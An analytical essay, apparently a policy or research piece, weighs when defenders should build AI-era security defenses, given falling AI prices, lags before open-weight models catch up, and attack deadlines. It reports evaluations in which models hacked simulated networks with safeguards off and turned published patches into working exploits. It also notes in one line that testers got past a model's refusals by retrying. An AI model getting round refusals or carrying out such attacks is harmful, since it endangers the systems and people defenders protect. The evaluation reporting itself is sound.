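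One of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. That is about 80-fold a year, far above the average. Much of the difference arises because prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score. The rate is 75-fold a year at first and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra, until competition brings the price down.

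If the slowdown is steady, a job that models have only just learned to do gets roughly 35 times cheaper in its first year and 9 times cheaper in its second. A team therefore saves the most by waiting when today's models can only just do the work, and much less when a two-year-old model could already do it. The decline also varied by subject, with prices falling 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics problems but only 7- to 10-fold on the games.

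Other estimates vary widely. An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. It compared prices per token, the short pieces of text companies bill by. But a model with cheaper tokens may use many more of them to answer the same question, so the newer figure, which measures cost per question, better reflects what a buyer pays. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites a study that found the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

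Prices can also fall without a new model. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of text sent to GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. OpenAI said that more efficient software had reduced its serving costs by 20%, so most of the cut must have come from other savings or a smaller profit margin. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so today's prices may be below the true cost. A defender who plans to buy AI labor in two years is partly betting that investors will still be covering those losses.

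### From an exam question to a finished job

The price of achieving a benchmark score leaves out most of the steps needed to make a program secure. A benchmark question comes with everything needed to answer it, and the grader already has the answer. Someone who wants a secure program has to find out what the program should do, give the model access to it, check the result, repeat failed attempts and get users to install the new version.

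Studies that try to price whole tasks disagree even more than the benchmark studies. Zhu collected prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and found that the price of AI of a given quality only about halved each year over 2025 and 2026. The price of a completed task stopped falling because token use by newer models that reason at length grew faster than the price per token fell. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data shifted Zhu's estimate of the yearly change in price by a factor of about 1.6. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) also uses measured costs per task, but finds that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

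These results may describe different buyers. Someone who sets a quality standard and keeps switching to the cheapest model that meets it can save a great deal. Someone who always uses the newest model may save nothing, because *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running frontier models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year.

How much defenders gain from falling AI prices depends on the task. A proof that a software library can't crash is equally useful whichever model wrote it, so a team can wait for the cheapest model that can do the job. A team that searches for flaws before attackers find them needs a model about as good as the attackers'. If attackers always move to the newest model, that team must too, and it gains little when models as good as last year's get cheaper.

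### Faster progress at Anthropic

Sometimes no model can yet do the job at any price, and the defender is waiting for one that can. That wait may be getting shorter. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

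At that pace, an improvement that used to take a year takes six months. A team that expected to wait until the end of 2028 for a capable enough model might have one by the end of 2027. But METR's estimate covers one company and doesn't measure prices. Outsiders also can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The estimate is also for tasks whose instructions make clear what counts as success, and many defensive projects start without such instructions.

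### Twenty person-years for one kernel, a few weeks for 123 libraries

Formal verification is the strongest case for waiting. The classic example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. A kernel controls what other programs can do with the computer's memory and hardware, so a flaw in it can expose everything else. Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The October 2026 proofs for 123 libraries took a few weeks.

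A defender who had postponed such a project would have given up little in quality, because a proof checker applies the same rules to a model's proof as to a person's. Waiting would also have left scarce experts free for years of other work. Programs also change, so people who finished a proof in 2025 might have to update it after every release, while a model could redo it cheaply.

But the seL4 team proved a stronger property, *functional correctness*, which, as Tolmach and Klaus explain, means that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input. The October proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks when particular tests feed a library less than 64 megabytes of data. A library for unpacking compressed files could meet that standard and still return the wrong contents every time, unless the test checked the contents. A kernel could likewise give one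 program access to another's memory without ever crashing, but this would violate a specification that required it to keep the programs' memory separate.

Claude's October proofs go further than the seL4 proof in one respect, because they cover the compiled instructions that the processor runs. The seL4 proof covered C source code, so it relied on the compiler to translate that code into instructions without mistakes. According to OpenNET, the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. This result is closer to seL4's because it checks code against a functional specification, though for one component rather than a whole kernel.

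Dividing 20 person-years by a few weeks doesn't show how fast the labor is getting cheaper, because the two efforts produced different guarantees. For a fair comparison, someone would have to verify the same program against the same specification twice. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, an article by a blockchain company, comes close to this. In July 2025 the company spent four person-weeks proving by hand that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. It now says it would not be surprised if AI could do more than 95% of that proof. The remaining 5% would be about one working day. This is a guess by people who know the proof well, and they have not reported repeating the work.

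Mathematics offers a more direct comparison. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that an early version of Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult proof steps but needed him as its "project manager". More recently, Anthropic had Claude write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was first proved in 1995. A group of mathematicians had started the same task in 2024 and expected it to take years. Claude took 11 days, with a person giving only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to work on next.

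The project needed software to coordinate the agents as well as a better model. The first attempts failed because dozens of copies of Claude, working together, lost track of the project and stopped cooperating well. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that tracked which theorems depended on which others. A defender who waits for a better model may still need someone to build the software that lets many copies of it work together.

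The October proofs were only for RISC-V chips, while far more computers in use have x86 chips, whose instructions are harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering the whole run of one x86 program on Linux. Zellic and V12 combined frontier models with expert guidance. They believe it is the first published proof of its kind, and they aim to develop a method that people can reuse on other programs. Defenders with x86 servers now have some reason to expect cheap proofs, but they can't yet get them for every program.

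### Why work with quick, checkable feedback gets cheaper first

AI is well suited to writing proofs because, as Kleppmann points out, the proof checker rejects each invalid attempt and the model tries again, so nobody has to read the failed proofs.

Suppose a model succeeds once in ten attempts and each attempt costs $1. If a program can check the results for almost nothing, a success costs $10 on average. If an expert has to check each attempt for $100, a success costs $1,010. If the price of AI labor then falls 13-fold, a success costs 77 cents with automatic checking but still about $1,001 with expert checking. The model has to become more reliable to make the expert-checked work much cheaper. If it succeeded half the time, the expert would check only two attempts per success on average, and the cost would fall to about $200.

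Quick checks also help models become more reliable. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of proofs, reward the ones that pass and repeat this many times without hiring anyone to grade them. But if the only test of a hospital's emergency plan is a real emergency, the developer may have to wait years for a single result.

Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which frontier models wrote formal specifications of real software systems. Their specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax, which a program can check immediately, but only about 46% on whether they matched the code. When the benchmark's makers asked Claude to specify one widely used program, it essentially reproduced the specification in a well-known paper. The result passed every automatic check but had little to do with the program. This supports Tolmach and Klaus's view that specifications are becoming the bottleneck.

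Fermat's Last Theorem didn't pose this difficulty because mathematicians already agreed on its statement, which fits on one line. Software can break rules that nobody wrote down. For example, an online shop might let customers use the same gift card twice. The program doesn't crash, so a tool that looks for crashes misses the bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Models can therefore help here too, but someone has to know how the shop's gift cards are supposed to work to confirm that the bug is real.

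In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people's ability to check work limits how much they can gain from AI. He expects engineers to build technology around the parts they can verify. He is very optimistic about formal verification but points out that verified systems can still have bugs. For a defender, this means proofs may become cheap years before it is cheap to establish that a whole system is safe.

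### More activity than output

AI does not seem to have made every part of software work cheaper at the same rate, because finished products have not increased as fast as code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

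Releases are the better measure for a defender because a fix protects users only once it is released. But the figures cover software in general and predate the models of late 2026. A security team that already knows which flaws to fix may release a larger share of its extra code than a company looking for its next product.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, offers one explanation in an analysis of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. If a project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding soon stops helping. If the other work initially takes half the time, even instant coding can at most double output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and in practice people can often replace some of the other work with more coding. In one commenter's example, trying out product ideas in code had become easier, but good ideas turned up about as often as before.

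Epoch AI tested the quality of finished work more directly in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore produce work that needs very different amounts of correction.

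The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so using a model to grade the work would not have solved the problem. They did better at analyzing a data center, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. None of this was security work. The results are of very little use to a team that needs a proof, but they are more relevant to a government deciding which threats to prepare for or a laboratory judging whether an experiment is dangerous.

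### When only part of the cost falls

Imagine that a water company wants to secure the software that controls its pumps, and that the project would cost $1 million today. AI can do 70% of it, mostly finding flaws and rewriting code. The other $300,000 pays engineers to visit the pumping stations, install the new software and train the staff. A year later, the first part is 13 times cheaper and the second costs the same:

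$700,000 / 13 + $300,000 ≈ $354,000

Waiting one year makes AI labor 13 times cheaper but the whole project only 2.8 times cheaper. The first year of waiting saves $646,000. The second saves about $50,000 more, bringing the total cost down to $304,000, and the third saves less than $4,000. The price of AI labor may keep falling at the same rate, but after the first year AI labor is only a small part of the project's cost.

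In general, if a share *a* of the cost falls by a factor *r* and the rest stays the same, the project becomes

1 / (a/r + 1 − a)

times cheaper. The table applies this to other shares, with AI labor falling 13-fold a year.

| Share of cost that falls | Times cheaper after one year | After two years | If AI labor were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 169 | No limit |
| 95% | 8.1 | 18 | 20 |
| 90% | 5.9 | 9.5 | 10 |
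| 70% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For the water company, the share of the work AI can do matters more than exactly how fast AI labor gets cheaper. If AI labor fell only 4.7-fold in price over the year, as it does for abilities that are two years old, the project would cost $449,000. If it fell 30-fold, the project would cost $323,000. But if AI could do 90% of the work instead of 70%, the project would cost $169,000 even at the 13-fold rate. The company would probably learn more from listing its costs than from settling which price index is right. The exception is if Zhu's finding for completed tasks holds for this kind of work, in which case the price doesn't fall at all and waiting saves nothing.

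The part that AI can't do may also become more expensive. Cheaper code usually means more code, and people have to test and approve it before it runs the pumps. If the extra testing and approval doubled the other $300,000, the project would cost $654,000 after a year, still about two-thirds of today's cost.

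## When must a defense be in place?

Waiting a year would save the water company $646,000, but only if nobody attacks its pumps before the new software is running. The company therefore has to work backward from the date of the threat. Suppose it expects attackers to have a tool that can take over the pumps in 24 months. Writing the software with today's models takes six months, and the engineers then need 12 months to visit the pumping stations and install it. The latest safe start is

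deadline − deployment time − building time = 24 − 12 − 6 = month 6

If a later model can write the software in one month, the latest safe start moves to month 11. Even a model that wrote it instantly would move the start only to month 12, because the engineers still have to visit the stations. A company that waited the full year for cheaper AI and then spent one month on the software would finish at month 25, a month too late.

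Better AI can therefore postpone the start of building by no more than the building time it saves. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that this saving is large for some threats and tiny for others. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. Mozilla and other makers of important software had a private version and used it to find and patch flaws before attackers could exploit them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' head start may have been enough. A few weeks would do little against a new pathogen, because vaccines and stockpiles are slow to produce.

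Publishing a software fix also carries a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studied fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. For flaws like these, the fix needs to reach users soon after developers publish it, so developers need to shorten that delay.

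### Secrets that outlast their encryption

People planning for quantum computers have worked backward in this way for years. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Such a machine is still in the future, but spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once it exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca summed up the danger in a simple inequality. An organization is late if

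x + y > z

where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y is the number of years it needs to change its systems, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption.

Suppose a clinic must keep its records private for 10 years, needs 5 years to install new encryption, and expects quantum computers to be able to break its current encryption 12 years from now. It will keep sending records under the old encryption until year 5, and the last of them must stay secret until year 15. Anyone who copied them could read them from year 12. To avoid this, the clinic would need the new encryption by year 2, so it should have started installing it three years ago.

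Stronger AI can shorten the time needed to replace old encryption by finding and rewriting the code that uses it. It can't shorten the time that messages must stay secret, since no later model can take back a message that a spy has already copied. It may also shorten the time until the old encryption is broken by finding new attacks.

AI seems to have brought some of these deadlines forward in December 2026. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption designed to resist quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The operators already faced a deadline of January 1, 2027 under CNSA 2.0, the agency's set of approved algorithms. The NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages and that some equipment bought today may be impossible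 to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). Officials worry about the collection because some of the data could still do damage a decade from now (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

The NSA cited recent discoveries by AI companies. On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) lists what they left out, including which algorithms are affected, what an attack would cost and whether it needs a quantum computer. Outsiders therefore have a reason to lower their estimate of z but can't tell by how much. OpenAI and Anthropic now intend to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.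 The internet company Cloudflare has brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027, which leaves it about a year for work it had expected to spread over as many as three.

Moving early is also risky because the new encryption may turn out to have weaknesses. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers about the mathematics behind two of the US post-quantum standards. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the standards, though Martin notes the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the standards' security. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography*, an article from the anoni.net community, adds that the papers are unrelated to the weaknesses the NSA cited, and that as of December 5 there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption now in use. The NSA advises operators to build *crypto-agility*,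 the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the whole system. This takes effort now but makes y smaller for every later change.

### The adaptation buffer

The deadline for defending against many AI threats depends on how a dangerous ability spreads. At first, only a leading company has a model with the ability, and it can monitor its customers and withdraw access. Later, someone publishes an open-weight model with the same ability that anyone can download. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time defenders have to prepare an *adaptation buffer*. It starts when the ability is clearly coming, which may be before any model has it, and ends when the ability is widely available.

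Toner expects every buffer to end because the cost of matching a given ability falls quickly. A task that needs one of the world's best computing clusters today may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. A government trying to keep the ability from everyone would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, which would be invasive and eventually fail. She would rather use the buffer to help operators of power grids and water systems rework their security, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring.

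She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the release of open models, or researchers can get better at predicting what the next models will be able to do. The total is

buffer = warning before the first capable model + delay until an open model matches it

so six months of extra warning are worth as much to a defender as six months of extra delay. The warning also doesn't restrict anyone's use of AI, but it helps only if people believe it and act on it.

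Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. A new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could also arrive together. Her argument is only about people misusing AI, and she is much less confident that society could adapt in this way to AI systems that escape human control.

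*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) offers a way to decide how to use the time available. It groups protective measures by where they interrupt the path from a new AI ability to the damage it causes. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, *defense* makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage if it does succeed. For a terrorist attack on a power grid, avoidance could be an international agreement to prosecute the attackers, defense could be AI that finds and repairs flaws in the grid's software, and remedy could be backup power for hospitals.

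These measures have different lead times, and some have different deadlines. A government can still set up a compensation scheme after an attack, but a hospital needs its generator before the power fails. If the grid operator can't repair its software in time, the hospital may still be able to install the generator, so missing one deadline doesn't make the rest of the work pointless.

Bernardi and colleagues also describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, put it in place, and measure how well it works. The first two steps take time before any building starts, so a schedule that leaves them out will start the work too late. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

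### How far behind are open-weight models?

The second part of the buffer is easier to measure. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of the best open-weight models with those of earlier closed models, which people can use only through the developer. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI therefore put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

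Lee and Barry (2026) made a newer estimate for Epoch AI in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They found that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model for hacking, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

General abilities seem to spread faster. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models in December using an index that combines many benchmarks. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

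The 93-day lag is slightly misleading for someone setting a deadline. A defender who began work when the closed model first reached Kimi's score had only 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4 and anyone could download an equally capable model. The lag grew to 93 days because no better open model came out for another 29 days. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a defender with access to those could have had longer.

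The measured lag also depends on the test. The forum study *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. This may be because answers to public questions get into the training data. If so, public benchmarks make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, and defenders have more time than those scores suggest.

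Safeguards and prices are unlikely to add much to these lags. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. A full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so an ability may also be cheaper to use by the time it is free to download.

### From an easy network to a hard one

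A lag of six or seven months helps with planning only if people can also predict when the first capable model will arrive. AISI's tests show how difficult that prediction is. One of its simulated networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and few defenses. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

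AISI then built harder networks with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted way in, so a model has to find a route the designers didn't know about. In *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that experts spent five months building it. AISI expected it to hold for some time, but OpenAI's two newest models broke in the first time AISI tried them.

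AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

In these results, the success rate went from zero to 100% between one model generation and the next, so anyone waiting for occasional successes before starting work would have had no warning. Counting the steps a model completes before it gets stuck can give earlier warning. On The Last Ones, for example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. But the next model may get past an obstacle that stopped all earlier ones and then finish quickly.

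Thesis9 also explains why the result doesn't mean that anyone can now break into a real company this way. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Defenders who notice an intruder can shut down accounts and disconnect machines, which might stop an attack that succeeds every time in an undefended simulation.

Even so, the result gives a rough earliest date to plan for. If open-weight models are 6.5 months behind, one that can break into Zero Energy would appear around mid-June 2027, counting from AISI's announcement. It could appear sooner, since both OpenAI models already existed when AISI made the announcement. But AISI cautioned in July that the lag it had measured might not hold for the large jumps in hacking ability that began with Mythos Preview.

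### Starting before the model exists

Suppose a national health agency wants to protect its hospitals against a kind of attack that no AI can yet carry out. Its engineers need four months to build the protective software, and the hospitals need eight months to test and install it. The agency expects an open-weight model to be able to carry out the attack 6.5 months after the first closed one. The hospitals need protection by then, so the latest safe start, counted from the day the closed model appears, is

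6.5 − 8 − 4 = −5.5 months

The agency has to start five and a half months before the closed model exists. If better AI cuts the building time to one month, the agency still has to start two and a half months ahead. The table gives the latest safe start for other lags, also counted from the closed model's arrival.

| Lag of open models | Four months to build | One month to build | Instant build |
|---|---|---|---|
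| 2 months | 10 months before | 7 months before | 6 months before |
| 4 months | 8 months before | 5 months before | 4 months before |
| 6.5 months | 5.5 months before | 2.5 months before | 1.5 months before |
| 10 months | 2 months before | 1 month after | 2 months after |

A two-month lag is close to Kimi K3.1 Pro's on general benchmarks when its weights came out. A ten-month lag is the upper end of what AISI measured for hacking in 2025. With a ten-month lag, the agency could see what the new model can do before starting on the software, provided it could then build the software in a month.

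In the column for a one-month build, the agency has to start two and a half months before the closed model exists. That may be impossible, because the model that makes building so fast might be the same closed model that brings the threat closer. If the agency waits for that model, it finishes building at month 1 and deploying at month 9, two and a half months after attackers get an open model. An agency that began with weaker AI five and a half months before the closed model appeared would finish on time, although it would pay more for the work.

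The agency could also do part of the deployment before the software exists. Hospitals can list their machines, agree on a testing procedure and schedule the installation. If this completes three of the eight months of deployment, the agency can wait for the new model, build in one month, deploy in five and finish at month 6, half a month early. It can also begin with the hospitals where an attack would do the most harm, so that any delay affects the others.

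All of these start dates depend on a forecast. In Toner's terms, the slower version of the project needs a buffer of 12 months. The lag provides 6.5 months, so the agency must learn of the threat at least 5.5 months before the first capable model appears. Nobody can predict a model's arrival this exactly, so a real plan has to allow for errors in the forecast.

### Is there more time than this?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who describe AI as a "normal technology", argue that AI will change jobs slowly because companies first have to build products, reorganize their work and deal with regulation. Slow change in jobs doesn't necessarily mean that society has plenty of time to defend itself.

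An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that an attacker doesn't have to go through a slow adoption process. A criminal group needs only a downloaded model and a computer to run it on, while hospitals and water companies have to approve new software, train staff and change how they work. Slow adoption therefore means a defense takes longer to deploy, but it doesn't necessarily delay the threat.

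Kapoor and Narayanan think society can cope with misuse for a different reason. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been finding software flaws at a scale no person could match. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to their own systems, so the tools became a normal part of security work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time, since many are poorly defended.

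Some attackers face delays as well. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, however good the model's advice is. This gives governments time after the model appears, and ways to intervene, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The release date of a capable open model is therefore an early estimate of when defenses against biological attacks must be in place, and probably a more accurate estimate for defenses against hacking. The deadline could also come before that release if someone steals a closed model or gets around its safeguards, two risks that Bernardi and colleagues mention.

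Kapoor and Narayanan believe that restricting access to AI will gain a few months at most, and that a single breakthrough in cheap training could erase that gain. Toner is more willing to delay open releases, but all three want most of the effort to go into making society harder to hurt. Their disagreement over how much institutions can do in a few months is harder to resolve. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say the US federal government is bad at work that requires many agencies to cooperate. If a defense takes a year to build, a few months' delay won't help much unless the work has already begun. Some measures, such as paying people to report software flaws or tracking access to dangerous biological materials, are useful whichever model poses the threat, so they can start without a forecast.

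## How can cost, deadline and risk be combined in one decision?

Suppose a port wants to rewrite the software that runs its cranes. The work would cost $10 million today and less with each month the port waits. Someone might use AI to break in and stop the cranes, but nobody knows whether or when this will happen, so the port has no deadline. It can still compare how much it would save by waiting another month with the damage it should expect from running the old software for that month.

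### A rule for when to start

Let C be the cost of the defense today and g the yearly rate at which that cost falls. Waiting saves money at a rate of gC per year.

Waiting also leaves the port unprotected for longer. Let D be the loss the defense would prevent in an attack, and h the yearly chance of an attack at the date the defense would enter service. Waiting then adds expected loss, the size of the damage times its chance of happening, at the rate hD. The port should wait while

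gC > hD

and start when the two are equal. C gets smaller as the price falls, so each further month saves less than the one before. If h stays the same, the best wait in years is

ln(gC / hD) / g

To illustrate the arithmetic, assume that the port's costs fall as fast as Epoch AI's benchmark prices, 13-fold a year, and that an attack would cost $100 million and has a 10% chance of happening each year. Then g is ln 13, or about 2.56. Waiting saves $25.6 million a year at first and adds $10 million a year in expected loss, so the best delay is about 4.4 months.

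By then the work costs $3.9 million instead of $10 million. But waiting has added $3.7 million in expected loss, so the net saving is only about $2.4 million. If an attack would cost $1 billion, waiting would add $100 million a year in expected loss, so the port should start now.

The best wait is also shorter if AI can't do all of the work. If only 70% of the cost falls, as in the water company's project, waiting initially saves money at a rate of $18 million a year. The best wait is then about 2.7 months, and the port gains only $0.8 million by waiting. The table gives the best wait for a $10 million project at other expected losses.

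| Expected loss per year of delay | Whole cost falls 13-fold a year | 70% of cost falls 13-fold a year | Whole cost halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 15.2 months | 13.5 months | 33.5 months |
| $5 million | 7.6 months | 6.0 months | 5.7 months |
| $10 million | 4.4 months | 2.7 months | Start now |
| $20 million | 1.2 months | Start now | Start now |
| $100 million | Start now | Start now | Start now |

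When the price falls faster, most of the saving comes in the first few months, so a faster fall doesn't always justify a longer wait. The longest wait that any rate of decline can justify is C/hD divided by e (about 2.718). For the port, C/hD is one year, so the limit is 4.4 months. A planner can calculate this limit without knowing how fast AI labor will get cheaper.

*You should delay engineering heavy research*, an essay for AI safety researchers, gives a similar rule in words, as a personal resolution not to begin a bigger project without a clear reason to do it now. By the rule above, an expected loss greater than the saving is such a reason.

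### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores interest, but including it would make little difference here. A 5% return on the unspent $10 million would add $0.5 million to the $25.6 million a year that the port saves by waiting.

It also assumes that the chance of an attack is low. A 10% yearly chance comes to a little under 4% over 4.4 months, and chances that small can be added up accurately enough. If an attack were almost certain within weeks, the port would need to consider whether it could be attacked again and whether the defense would still be worth building afterwards.

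Most importantly, the rule assumes that a single funder pays the whole cost and suffers the whole loss. If the cranes stop, factories and shops that depend on the port lose money too. Suppose the port would lose $100 million and everyone else $900 million. The port would then do best to wait 4.4 months, but the region as a whole would be better off if the port started today. A government could persuade the port to start today by paying part of the cost, but if the port expects the government to pay eventually, it has another reason to wait.

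### Why a changing risk makes lead time matter

The rule doesn't include lead time. Suppose the new crane software takes a year to write and install. The port will be unprotected for that year whenever the work starts, so a one-month delay adds one month of exposure. If the chance of an attack is constant, that extra month adds the same expected loss whether the lead time is a week or three years.

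If the chance of an attack is rising, a longer lead time pushes the extra month without the software into a more dangerous period. Suppose the chance is 2% a year now and doubles every six months. The port should wait 7.7 months if it could have the software running at once, but only 3.5 months if the lead time is one year. With a lead time of two years it should start now, because the yearly chance of an attack will have reached 32% by the time the software is running.

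If the deadline is known, the risk is zero before that date and high after it. Waiting adds no risk until the last safe start date, which is also the cheapest safe time to start. If attackers will get the tool they need in month 18 and the lead time is eight months, the port should start in month 10, when the work costs $1.2 million.

An uncertain deadline makes the same defense much more expensive. Suppose the tool is equally likely to arrive on any day between months 12 and 24, and attackers will use it immediately. With $100 million at stake, the port should be ready by month 12, so it has to start in month 4 and pay $4.3 million. If it planned for the midpoint, month 18, it would save $3.1 million but have a 50% chance of being late, an expected loss of $50 million. If the port had a perfect forecast of the date by month 4, it could start at the last safe moment and save $2.7 million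 on average.

### Waiting to learn more

Better information can also show that a defense isn't needed at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that attackers will ignore cranes and go after the port's payment system instead. The new crane software is worth $30 million if they do attack the cranes and nothing if they don't. To separate this from the effect of falling prices, suppose the cost stays at $10 million. Building now is worth

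0.5 × $30 million − $10 million = $5 million

Suppose the port will know in six months which system attackers prefer, and that if they prefer cranes, waiting until then costs it $3 million in expected damage. If it waits and builds only if necessary, the plan is worth

0.5 × ($30 million − $3 million − $10 million) = $8.5 million

So waiting is better, even though building now would be worthwhile. The extra $3.5 million is the *option value* of waiting, which is what the port gains by keeping the choice open. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Tewari's summary of this research in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) is that a company that can't get its money back should usually demand more than a small expected profit before it commits.

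But the theory can also favor building early. The port can't recover the $10 million if it builds too soon, but it may also be unable to undo the damage if it builds too late. Suppose an intruder could copy the port's security plans during the six months, which would raise the expected damage from $3 million to $12 million. Waiting is then worth only $4 million, less than building now. Option value is therefore a weak reason to delay when an attack would do permanent damage or when the defense would miss its deadline. It is also weak when the port already has a good idea of what it will learn. If there is a 90% chance that attackers will choose the cranes, waiting is worse than building now even if the expected damage is only $3 million, because the port will probably need the software anyway.

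Economists have applied these ideas to cybersecurity. *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos et al., 2017) finds that the option to invest in security is worth more when a patch is more likely to become available. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) finds that a higher attack rate makes security spending more valuable because it prevents larger expected losses. When attacks come in clusters, one attack is a reason to expect more soon, so a port that has decided to wait should recalculate if another port is attacked.

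People can sometimes pay to answer a question instead of waiting, and some questions stay open until someone does. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* advises donors who hope to know more later to list the facts that would change their plans, then fund projects to find them out. The port could hire a team to try to break into both of its systems, which might answer its question in one month instead of six.

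### Small trials and full commitments

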